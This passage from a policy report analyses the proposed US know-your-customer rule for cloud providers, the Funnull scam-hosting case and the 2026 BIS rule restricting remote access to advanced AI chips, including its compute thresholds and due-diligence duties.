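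Violations could bring a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and wilful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Enforcement made a large difference to compliance in banking. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

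### Exemptions and the power to name customers

A provider could get an exemption from the identification programme by persuading the commerce secretary that it had a good system for deterring abuse. The provider would look for "red flags" such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or complaints from victims, and respond by monitoring the account, contacting the customer or closing the account. The commerce department would also consider whether the provider cooperated with police and shared threat information with other companies. An exempt provider might know less about who its customers are but more about what their accounts do, which is more useful against some kinds of abuse.

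The commerce secretary could also impose "special measures" that would forbid providers to serve a named foreign person or customers in a named country, or set conditions on doing so. The secretary would need reasonable grounds to conclude that the person had a pattern of using American IaaS for malicious cyber activity, or that the country had a significant number of people doing so. Before acting, the secretary would have to consult other departments and consider the harm to American providers and legitimate customers.

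A measure would expire after a year unless the secretary extended it. The rule's text would give providers 180 days to comply, although Commerce's introduction says the decision would take effect after 30. A hacker who changes servers every week could move several times in even 30 days. Commerce would have to get its evidence of misuse from intelligence agencies, victims or the providers. A provider could apply a ban only to accounts it could connect to the banned person.

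### Reporting a foreign customer's AI training

The reporting duty would apply when a provider had "knowledge" of a transaction that "results or could result in" a foreign person training a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber use. Commerce's examples of such abilities included finding software vulnerabilities and choosing targets. It left the technical test for these models to later notices, so the proposal contains no computing-power threshold. Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations.

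A provider would also count as knowing something if it was aware of a high probability that it was true, and Commerce could infer knowledge if the provider had deliberately avoided finding out. A provider that had rented tens of thousands of AI chips to one foreign customer for months would have difficulty claiming it didn't know, because its bills would show roughly how large a training run was possible.

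Commerce gave examples of when a company must report. In one, an American company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for its own servers. It must report the deal if it has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model. In another, an American company is training a modest model for a foreign client, and must report once it realises partway through that the model will be more capable than planned.

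A provider would have 15 days to report. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to tell its provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The report would contain the customer's identity, owners and payment details, and the following information about the training:

- an estimate of the number of operations
- the expected start and end dates
- training practices, apparently including the model of chip
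- how the customer protects the model's weights (its parameters), and any serious security breach in the past four years.

This is the only duty in the proposal that would regularly give the government evidence of how customers use the servers, and that evidence would be limited. The report would not have to cover the training data, the model's purpose or any safety tests. The provider would have to ask the customer about security breaches and would struggle to check the answer. Egan and Heim, who favour know-your-customer rules, concede that customers' plans are also hard to verify.

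Commerce could ask follow-up questions, but a foreign customer would not need its permission to start training. The reporting duty did not cover American customers, because Biden's order had separately required developers themselves to report.

### The cost, and the objections

Commerce estimated that compliance would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies resell cloud services. For the low estimate, it counted about 25 direct providers. For the high one, it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though it acknowledged that most of them probably don't sell IaaS.

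The low estimate is hard to believe. Commerce assumed that an employee would take 20 minutes on average to identify a customer, verify the details and keep the record. If one large provider signed up 100,000 foreign customers a year, this would take about 33,000 hours and cost $3.3 million at $100 an hour, 12 times the low estimate for the whole industry. Automated checks would cost less, but fraudsters can more easily practise beating them. Commerce also allowed 20 minutes for a report on AI training, which seems very little for a form that covers four years of security breaches. It said it lacked the data to estimate the value of the proposal's benefits.

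Commerce received 21 public comments on its September 2021 advance notice, which predated the AI duties. It responded to them in the 2024 proposal and took more comments until 29 April 2024.

Most commenters expected the checks to be costly, and many asked for freedom to adapt them to the risk. Commerce largely agreed, and its proposal let providers design their own programmes, let American resellers adopt their supplier's programme, and offered the exemption for good anti-abuse systems. It refused to exempt small companies as a group, because hackers could then rent servers from them.

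The proposal raised privacy concerns because European and Californian law restrict how companies handle personal data. The Commerce Department replied that it had tried to make the rule consistent with other obligations, saying that either the law did not protect the information in question or an exception applied. The reply was brief for such a hard question, since a European customer's payment details and log-in times could end up with the US government.

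Some commenters thought foreign customers would move to foreign providers for fear of the special measures. Commerce answered that the secretary would have to consider any serious competitive disadvantage before imposing one. This does not address customers who leave because they dislike the identity checks themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring raised this worry about the 2024 proposal and noted that America's allies had not announced similar requirements, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site on computer crime. Egan and Heim's scheme would lose fewer customers because only those training the largest models would face the checks, but Egan and Heim also thought the United States would need its allies to join in the long run.

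Others objected that skilled hackers would get around any identity check. Commerce recorded this objection in its summary without answering it directly.

### Funnull

Funnull, a content delivery network based in the Philippines with a Chinese administrator, is a good test of that last objection. It served criminals' websites, many of them fake investment platforms used for "pig butchering". In these scams, someone befriends a victim online and persuades them to put more and more money into a fictitious investment. On 29 May 2025 the US government sanctioned Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* linked Funnull to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI, and to more than $200 million in losses reported by American victims.

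The Treasury says that Funnull bought internet addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and resold them to criminals. When a victim clicked on a scam site's link, Funnull routed them through a chain of domain names it controlled to one of those addresses. Businesses rarely block addresses belonging to Amazon or Microsoft, because thousands of legitimate sites may share them.

The security firm Silent Push's *Infrastructure Laundering* found in January 2025 that Funnull had rented more than 1,200 addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. The providers removed most of them within a few weeks, but new ones soon appeared. Silent Push could see the addresses in public records of domain names, so its evidence for them is good, but it could not see how Funnull had obtained the accounts. Amazon told the firm that the accounts had used "fraudulent methods" to get servers that Funnull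 never paid for, and that it had suspended all the accounts it knew of. According to KrebsOnSecurity, Amazon would not say whether Funnull had used hacked accounts, stolen card details or something else.

How well the proposed checks would have worked depends on which method Funnull used.

| How Funnull might get an account | What the checks would probably find | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An invented name and a stolen card | Documents or payment details that don't match a real person | Refusal, if the provider checks before opening the account |
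| A genuine customer's hacked account | The genuine customer's details, and perhaps log-ins from unfamiliar places | Funnull gets in |
| A real person who lends their name (an "account mule") | The mule's true identity | Funnull gets in, but police have someone to question |
| An American mule or a stolen American identity | A customer who appears to be American | The identity rules stop applying |
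| A foreign front company that resells servers | Registration papers, stated owners and a written programme | Depends on how closely the provider reads them |

Silent Push says Funnull used mules, and its researcher Zach Edwards told KrebsOnSecurity that Amazon had confirmed this. If so, the rule would have hindered Funnull but not shut it out. Funnull relied on opening accounts faster than the providers could close them, and it would have had to slow down if every account needed a new person with convincing documents. The payment and contact records might also have helped a provider link the mules' accounts.

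Funnull's business fits the proposal's definition of a foreign reseller almost exactly, because it rented capacity and resold it. If it had admitted this, it would have needed a programme for verifying its own customers, many of whom were criminals, so it had a strong reason to pose as an ordinary customer instead.

Monitoring customers' behaviour might have worked better than any of these. In January 2025 Silent Push pointed out that Funnull routed its traffic through only three domain names, so a provider could have watched for newly rented addresses that linked to any of them. This requires no identity documents, and the exemption would have encouraged this kind of monitoring. But it works only until the criminals notice and switch domains. Silent Push's *Post-Sanction Persistence* (2026) counted more than 175 randomly generated routing domains in place of the nine main ones the network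 had previously used.

Commerce might not have been able to use its special measures against Funnull's main business. The proposal defines malicious cyber activity as an attempt to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers or the information on them. Scammers who run a fake investment site trick victims into sending money and don't need to break into any computer. Funnull did tamper with a widely used code library in 2024 to redirect visitors from legitimate websites, which probably meets the definition. The Treasury acted under a different order, which also covers the theft of money by cyber means.

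The sanctions had much the same legal effect as a special measure naming Funnull, and they applied immediately. On the day of the announcement, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that Microsoft's addresses had disappeared from Funnull's network while some of Amazon's remained. Amazon said it had stopped hundreds of attempts that year. But according to the 2026 report, one of the network's routing domains was using Microsoft addresses again between June and November 2025, and one Amazon address stayed in use for seven consecutive months that year. The network was working through mules and had set up new front companies. One of them, Bole CDN, said it had served 10,000 clients since 2015, but its web address dated from March 2025.

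Silent Push sells tools for tracking such networks, and its figure of $300 million in reported losses a day is implausible given the Treasury's total. Its dated observations of particular addresses are more reliable, and they suggest that a legal ban had little effect when providers could not recognise the banned customer. Silent Push's *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts* reported that not every company promptly closed the sanctioned administrator's accounts, even though the name was known.

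A foreign company that wanted to train a large AI model would find these tricks much harder to use. A scam site needs one cheap server for a few days, while a large training run needs thousands of scarce chips on one network for weeks or months. Egan and Heim point out that a customer usually has to negotiate for those chips with the provider's sales staff. A few hundred mules with stolen cards could not easily assemble such a cluster. The ownership checks would matter most against the more realistic danger, which is a well-funded shell company or a respectable-looking reseller that pays its bills on time.

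### The rule's status in December 2026

The proposal has no legal force, so it does not require American providers to verify foreign customers or report those customers' AI training. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on text collected in March 2025. No final version appears to have followed by December 2026. The licence rule now in force for remote access to advanced chips is a separate measure.

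Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025. This did not automatically withdraw the proposed rule, but it removed the instruction and the delegated authority behind the AI reports. The specific demand that foreign resellers verify their customers also came from Biden's order. Commerce could try to keep some version of that demand, because Trump's 2021 order also mentions customers who rent through someone else.

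The repeal did not cover the 2021 order, which still supports the identification programmes, the records, the exemptions and the special measures. Commerce could make those parts of the proposal final, though it might well ask for comments again after such a long delay. Providers would then have to learn the names and owners of their foreign customers, but they would not have to tell the government when one of those customers was training a large AI model. Restoring that duty would require a new presidential order or an act of Congress.

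## The 2026 US rule on remote access to advanced chips

The 2024 proposal would have made American cloud providers identify their foreign customers. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 also affects foreign providers. Under it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will provide a large amount of computing to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule can therefore stop a company in Malaysia or Brazil from renting computing power to a Chinese company, even when no American company is a party to the rental.

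### Renting chips that a company cannot buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restriction applies to Chinese companies as well as to Chinese territory. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes it as worldwide, so a Shanghai company would need a licence to have the chips shipped to its office in Jakarta.

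A Chinese company could, however, rent advanced chips in Jakarta. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer who logs in from Shanghai receives no chip, so on this view nobody has exported anything. Many Chinese AI developers came to depend on computing capacity rented abroad.

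The Wall Street Journal traced one such arrangement in November 2025. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, an American server maker partly owned by the Chinese company Inspur. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. The racks went into a data centre in Jakarta for use by INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. Each rack holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so INF Tech got access to about 2,300 chips that it could not have bought without a licence.

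Indosat knew who the final user was, because INF Tech was its customer. Nvidia was two sales away, so its order records may not have included INF Tech's name. It is less clear what Aivres knew, though a company selling $100 million of AI servers to a telephone operator has good reason to ask who will use them. Nobody in the chain had much need for secrecy, because the rental was legal under the usual reading of the rules.

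US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), an article on the technology news site The Next Web.

BIS had already treated remote access as an export problem in January 2026, when it opened a route for selling chips to China that perform roughly as well as Nvidia's H200. One condition was that the buyer have know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. This condition covered who could log in to chips that a Chinese buyer had lawfully acquired, but not Chinese companies renting better chips elsewhere.

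### How section 744.24 turns a rental into an export matter

The new control is section 744.24 of the export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) presents it as a "logical extension" of the limits on selling chips. (The document says "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules said "artificial intelligence", because a recent executive order requires it.)

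BIS attached the licence requirement to the movement of the chips instead of reversing its old opinions and declaring that renting out computing is an export. Three kinds of transaction need a licence: an export from the United States, a re-export from one foreign country to another, and a transfer within a foreign country. Under export law, a transfer within a country includes a change in an item's use or user, so a chip can stay in the same rack in Jakarta and still count as transferred when the operator puts it to a new use.

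Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips from a server maker in Taiwan. Several facts determine whether section 744.24 applies.

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule covers advanced AI chips, computers containing them, certain related products, and the associated software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Many US export rules exempt a foreign-made product if only a small share of its value is American. This rule has no such exemption, so the Taiwanese company cannot avoid it by building the chips into its own servers.

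This part of the rule covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries. It includes China, which for export purposes includes Hong Kong. The test applies wherever the user is located, so it covers a Chinese company's engineers in Singapore but not a French company's engineers in Beijing.

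Those customers must get access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of computing power, added up across all the chips. Access can be direct or indirect, so a Shanghai company that rents through a Singapore reseller still counts.

The server maker needs a licence if it has "knowledge" at the time of the sale that the data centre will be used in this way. Export law defines "knowledge" broadly.

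If the Malaysian company honestly plans to serve only Malaysian banks, the Taiwanese seller needs no licence under section 744.24. If the banks leave a year later and the company offers the machines to a Chinese developer, the machines' owner or operator must then get a licence for the change of use, whether or not it took part in the original sale.

The rule also covers rentals that began before it appeared. A data centre that was already providing computing above the threshold to these customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026 (by 17 February 2027) to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough. Under a long-standing executive order, US agencies can take up to 90 days to decide an application, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not have a decision until the deadline. BIS says it will judge applications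 case by case, so refusal is not automatic.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shopper or videos for a social media user. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security.

The Malaysian company is also affected by a separate part of the rule, which requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted from those countries unusually high. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this country licence if the supplier files reports, which Stan says are monthly. Amazon could therefore equip its own data centre in Singapore without the country licence, but it would still need a licence under section 744.24 to give a Chinese customer access above the threshold there.

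Data centres inside the United States appear to be outside section 744.24. BIS describes its target as "overseas data centers", and a chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia has not been exported. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' access over the internet to controlled items directly, instead of working through shipments and transfers. The House of Representatives has passed the Act.

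### How many chips make 12 million

TPP is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it is half as fast, but each number is twice as long, so the result is the same. If a chip's results differ between formats, the highest is its TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the measure in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

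The conversion for the H100 is then 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or just under 758. The other figures below also come from Nvidia's published speeds.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to pass the threshold | Servers of eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |
| B300 (2025) | 54,000 | 223 | 28 |

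The threshold stays fixed while chips improve, so it takes fewer chips from each new generation to exceed it. At the B200's rating, INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Jakarta would total about 83 million, nearly seven times the limit.

This is a low threshold by the standards of the leading AI companies, which train on tens of thousands of chips. A customer just below it whose chips ran at 40% of their top speed would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

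But useful models need far less than that. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips in about 2.8 million chip-hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips but the same TPP, so that cluster would have a total TPP of about 32 million and need a licence today. A developer could still train the same model without a licence on 757 H800s, just under the threshold, but the run would take about five months instead of two, if the smaller cluster worked as efficiently.

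TPP also measures speed, not the amount of work done. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for two years stays below the threshold, while one that rents 1,000 for a month exceeds it, even though the first gets almost 17 times as much computing. Section 744.24 sets no limit on total use, though a provider could calculate it from its bills.

### Splitting a customer across sites

Suppose a Chinese company wants 1,200 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 19 million. If its provider puts 400 in each of three data centres, each site supplies only about 6.3 million, roughly half the threshold.

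This works only if the three sites are separate. The rule counts "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A large provider runs its regions in much this way, so its three sites might well count as one and need a licence. The firm advises operators of several sites to consider whether to separate computing for Chinese customers from the rest.

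Suppose the customer rents the same 1,200 chips from three unrelated providers. Each provider supplies 400 chips and has no reason to count the others'. The customer could connect the three clusters itself, using the training methods that need only occasional communication between sites. It is unclear whether the three providers' buildings would count as linked data centres if the customer made the connections. Even if they did, a provider that knew nothing of the other two would probably lack the knowledge that section 744.24 requires. I suspect this is the easiest way around the threshold, although a customer that needed 20,000 chips would have to find more than two dozen willing providers.

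The rule is unclear about whether a provider must add together the computing power rented by different Chinese customers in the same building. If two customers each rent 400 H100s, neither comes near the limit, but their combined processing performance of 12.7 million exceeds it. In the introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one sentence to computing power for "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies". The provider needs a licence if the limit applies to the companies' combined computing power, but not if it applies to each entity separately. A cautious provider will add them together, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies raise the question of how to count computing power in their comments to BIS.

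### What a provider is taken to know

Section 744.24 uses the same broad standard of knowledge as the 2024 identity-check proposal, which borrowed it from export law. Under this standard, being aware that something is highly likely counts as knowing it, and officials can infer that awareness from deliberate efforts not to find out.

So a provider that had reason to investigate cannot use its failure to do so as a defense, though it may have a defense if it investigated and found nothing. Three hypothetical rentals of 500 B200s illustrate when a provider would probably have a defense.

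In the first case, the tenant is the Singapore subsidiary of a well-known Beijing company. The provider knows this from the contract, so not knowing what the workload does would not excuse it.

In the second example, the tenant is a two-month-old Singapore company that has no products, pays from a bank in Shenzhen and will not name its owners. The provider accepts payment and asks nothing further. It has never seen a document naming a Chinese parent, but a court could easily find that it was aware of a high probability that one existed or had deliberately avoided finding out.

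In the third case, the tenant is an established Singapore software company. The provider checks the public register, asks about the owners, and gets a signed statement that the tenant will use the chips itself. The tenant secretly sublets them to a company in Hangzhou. The provider probably lacks knowledge of this until a warning sign appears, such as administrators who always log in from Hangzhou. The provider's control plane records those log-ins, so the provider would be taking a risk by not reading them.

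BIS's general guidance to exporters has long followed the same logic. An exporter can normally accept what its customer says if nothing looks suspicious, but must inquire if there are warning signs. BIS also tells companies not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from volunteering information. The requirements can be strict, as in another export rule, which covers companies part-owned by blacklisted ones. According to JD Supra's *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications*, an exporter that knows of a blacklisted owner must work out the size of its share or seek a licence, and knowledge includes having "reason to know".

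Each company's liability in the chain depends on what it knew when it made its own transaction. If the Jakarta deal took place now, Indosat could hardly deny knowing about INF Tech. Nvidia might be able to, unless Aivres or the size and destination of the order had given it reason to suspect INF Tech's involvement.

### What the provider must check

BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. Its own summary of the rule, and the earlier guidance that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes, identify these points to establish:

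- where the customer has its headquarters
- who its ultimate parent is, and where that parent has its headquarters
- whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls any of it, directly or indirectly.

The last check covers more companies than the licence requirement. A Singapore start-up with a 20% Chinese shareholder does not have a Chinese parent, so renting to it needs no licence under section 744.24, but the provider must still find out about the shareholder. Presumably BIS wants to expose companies whose official headquarters exists only on paper. Some cases will be hard to judge, such as a firm that moves its head office from Shanghai to Singapore but keeps most of its engineers in Shanghai.

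The threshold also requires a provider to keep a running total of the TPP it supplies to these customers at each group of linked sites. Under the rule on changes of use, it needs to know when a customer comes under a Chinese parent company or starts passing capacity on to someone else. Checks at sign-up alone would miss both changes. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) had already said in February that operators were expected to run risk-based checks in return for access to controlled chips, so careful companies will already have some checks in place.

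A provider can do all of these checks from contracts, company registers, invoices and log-in records, without watching what the chips are calculating. It could comply even if every customer used confidential computing, because the rule depends on who the customer is and how many chips it has.

Only the exemption for recommender systems depends on what the customer does with the chips. Several of the Chinese companies with the biggest recommender systems, including ByteDance and Alibaba, also train large language models. If one of them rented 2,000 B200s to improve its video recommendations, then used them at night to train a chatbot, the chip count and the customer's name would stay the same. To verify what the customer said, the provider would have to examine the workload or its telemetry. Telemetry might not be enough, because the published tests mostly separate training from other work,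 and recommender systems need training too.

BIS could require customers to declare their models and accept audits as a condition of the exemption. Otherwise, the provider will probably ask for a signed promise and have little way to check it.

### Sellers go further than the rule

In early November, before BIS acted, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. The newspaper's five unnamed sources said that the condition applied only to new contracts and that Nvidia's sales staff delivered it verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*).

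Nvidia's condition limits the share of a provider's business that can go to Chinese companies, while the rule limits the amount of computing. A provider with 10,000 B200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's condition, but 4,900 is about 15 times the rule's threshold. A provider with 600 could rent 294 to them and stay within both limits.

After the rule took effect, some sellers of Nvidia chips adopted a much stricter condition. They told neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, that they would supply no chips if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a CNBC report based on two unnamed people, so it is uncertain how common the condition is.

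Refusing every customer with Chinese tenants would be a sensible policy for a server maker, even though the rule permits small rentals, because the maker cannot monitor how many chips a distant customer rents to whom. It would lose few sales while demand for chips exceeds supply. The policy would hurt Chinese companies that wanted only a few dozen chips, and the neoclouds that served them. Microsoft may have reasoned similarly when it suspended Nayara, but Nayara had a contract it could take to court, which a neocloud usually lacks when a supplier declines a new order.

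Nvidia has also reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Malaysia told 117 approved data centre projects to comply with the US rule, according to the Financial Times. Section 744.24 applies to foreign data centres everywhere, although some news reports suggest that it affects only those in the five named countries.

### How much business has moved

Within a week of the rule taking effect, sellers were offering thousands of B300s that were meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, told CNBC that the rule directly caused this, and that one seller had said so. Stan (2026) reports Duhamel's account and those of two unnamed people in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*.

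Data centres in Asia were also looking for American and European tenants. Ronit Jain, chief executive of the New York start-up Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg that neoclouds which had been selling to Tencent and other Chinese companies now had spare capacity. On Liquid Compute's index, the rent of a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November (Stan (2026), *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*).

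Duhamel and Jain see the market up close, but both run businesses that profit when chips or capacity change hands. The price index is better evidence, and it suggests the rule has had a modest effect so far. The rental price was still 58% higher than a year earlier, and supply-chain sources told the Taiwanese newspaper China Times that new B300 orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. Part of the fall in price may also have come before the rule, since the index covers most of November.

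Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that she expected results to stay strong because demand far exceeded supply. If she is right, Nvidia will lose few sales overall, and Asian operators would bear most of the losses. They borrowed and built for Chinese tenants, and may now have to accept lower rents from customers farther away.

### Were the old rentals legal?

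Companies that rented chips to Chinese customers before November also have reason to worry because, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS uses the rule to make "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those rentals.

The operators' best defence is that BIS told the industry in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing capacity was outside the export rules, and companies invested on that basis. Wiley Rein's guide to the rule states that export controls did not previously bar data centres from offering such remote access. Greenberg Traurig adds that BIS's guidance had told genuine data centre operators already using advanced chips that they did not have to stop if they otherwise obeyed the rules.

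The old opinions, however, were about the service, and someone still had to ship the chips. BIS writes that a licence was already needed to export advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" China. If "for" includes servers that an Indonesian company buys to rent to one particular Shanghai company, the seller may have needed a licence all along. That reading is harder to apply to a cloud company that bought chips for general use and later found a Chinese customer. BIS had also warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to train models for Chinese parties could need a licence if the supplier knew the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

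Civil penalties for export violations can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $200 million on a $100 million sale of servers. But prosecuting companies that followed the government's published advice would be unattractive, and officials may find the threat of prosecution more useful for persuading operators to apply for licences.

### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS has few officers abroad and cannot enter a data centre in Johor to inspect its customer list. It depends on operators to report on their own business, usually in a licence application, and on suppliers to refuse to supply those that don't. An operator that needs more Nvidia chips next year has a strong reason to cooperate, but one that already has all the chips it wants has less to fear from "future export restrictions", although it would still need spare parts, software and support.

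BIS also says it will watch for host governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. It could also put companies on the Entity List, its export blacklist. Malaysia's instruction to its 117 projects suggests that at least one government takes the warning seriously. China has threatened countermeasures, so an Asian provider could face a penalty from one side or the other, as Microsoft's customers did under sanctions.

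The drafting may cause trouble too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will still have to interpret the text, including the unclear points about linked sites and multiple customers. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the comment period, and will accept comments until 19 January 2027. The threshold or the counting method could therefore change, but the deadline for existing rentals is only four weeks after comments close.

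### Rented chips and smuggled ones

Chinese companies that lose their rented chips can still get computing power by using Chinese chips, renting below the threshold, or buying smuggled chips. In 2026, US prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China. B300 servers were still on sale in Shenzhen's grey market in late November for up to $3.4 million each, and one vendor there said he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

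Renting a server with eight B300s for a year costs about $504,000 at $7.19 per chip-hour. The most expensive server in Shenzhen costs nearly seven years' rent, before electricity, and comes with no guarantee from Nvidia. Few companies could afford to replace thousands of rented chips by buying servers at that price. The rule should therefore reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers, at least until Chinese chips improve or enough small rentals make up the difference.

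Nvidia argues that such restrictions weaken American influence. It said in November that America "cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide". The company has an obvious commercial interest in this view, but Egan and Heim's case for identity checks over a ban supports a similar conclusion. A provider in Jakarta can switch off a tenant's chips, which nobody outside China can do to a server in a Shenzhen warehouse.

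BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so it could preserve some of that control by licensing operators that agree to report on their Chinese tenants and suspend them on request. But a licence does little for an operator whose suppliers refuse to sell to anyone with Chinese tenants.
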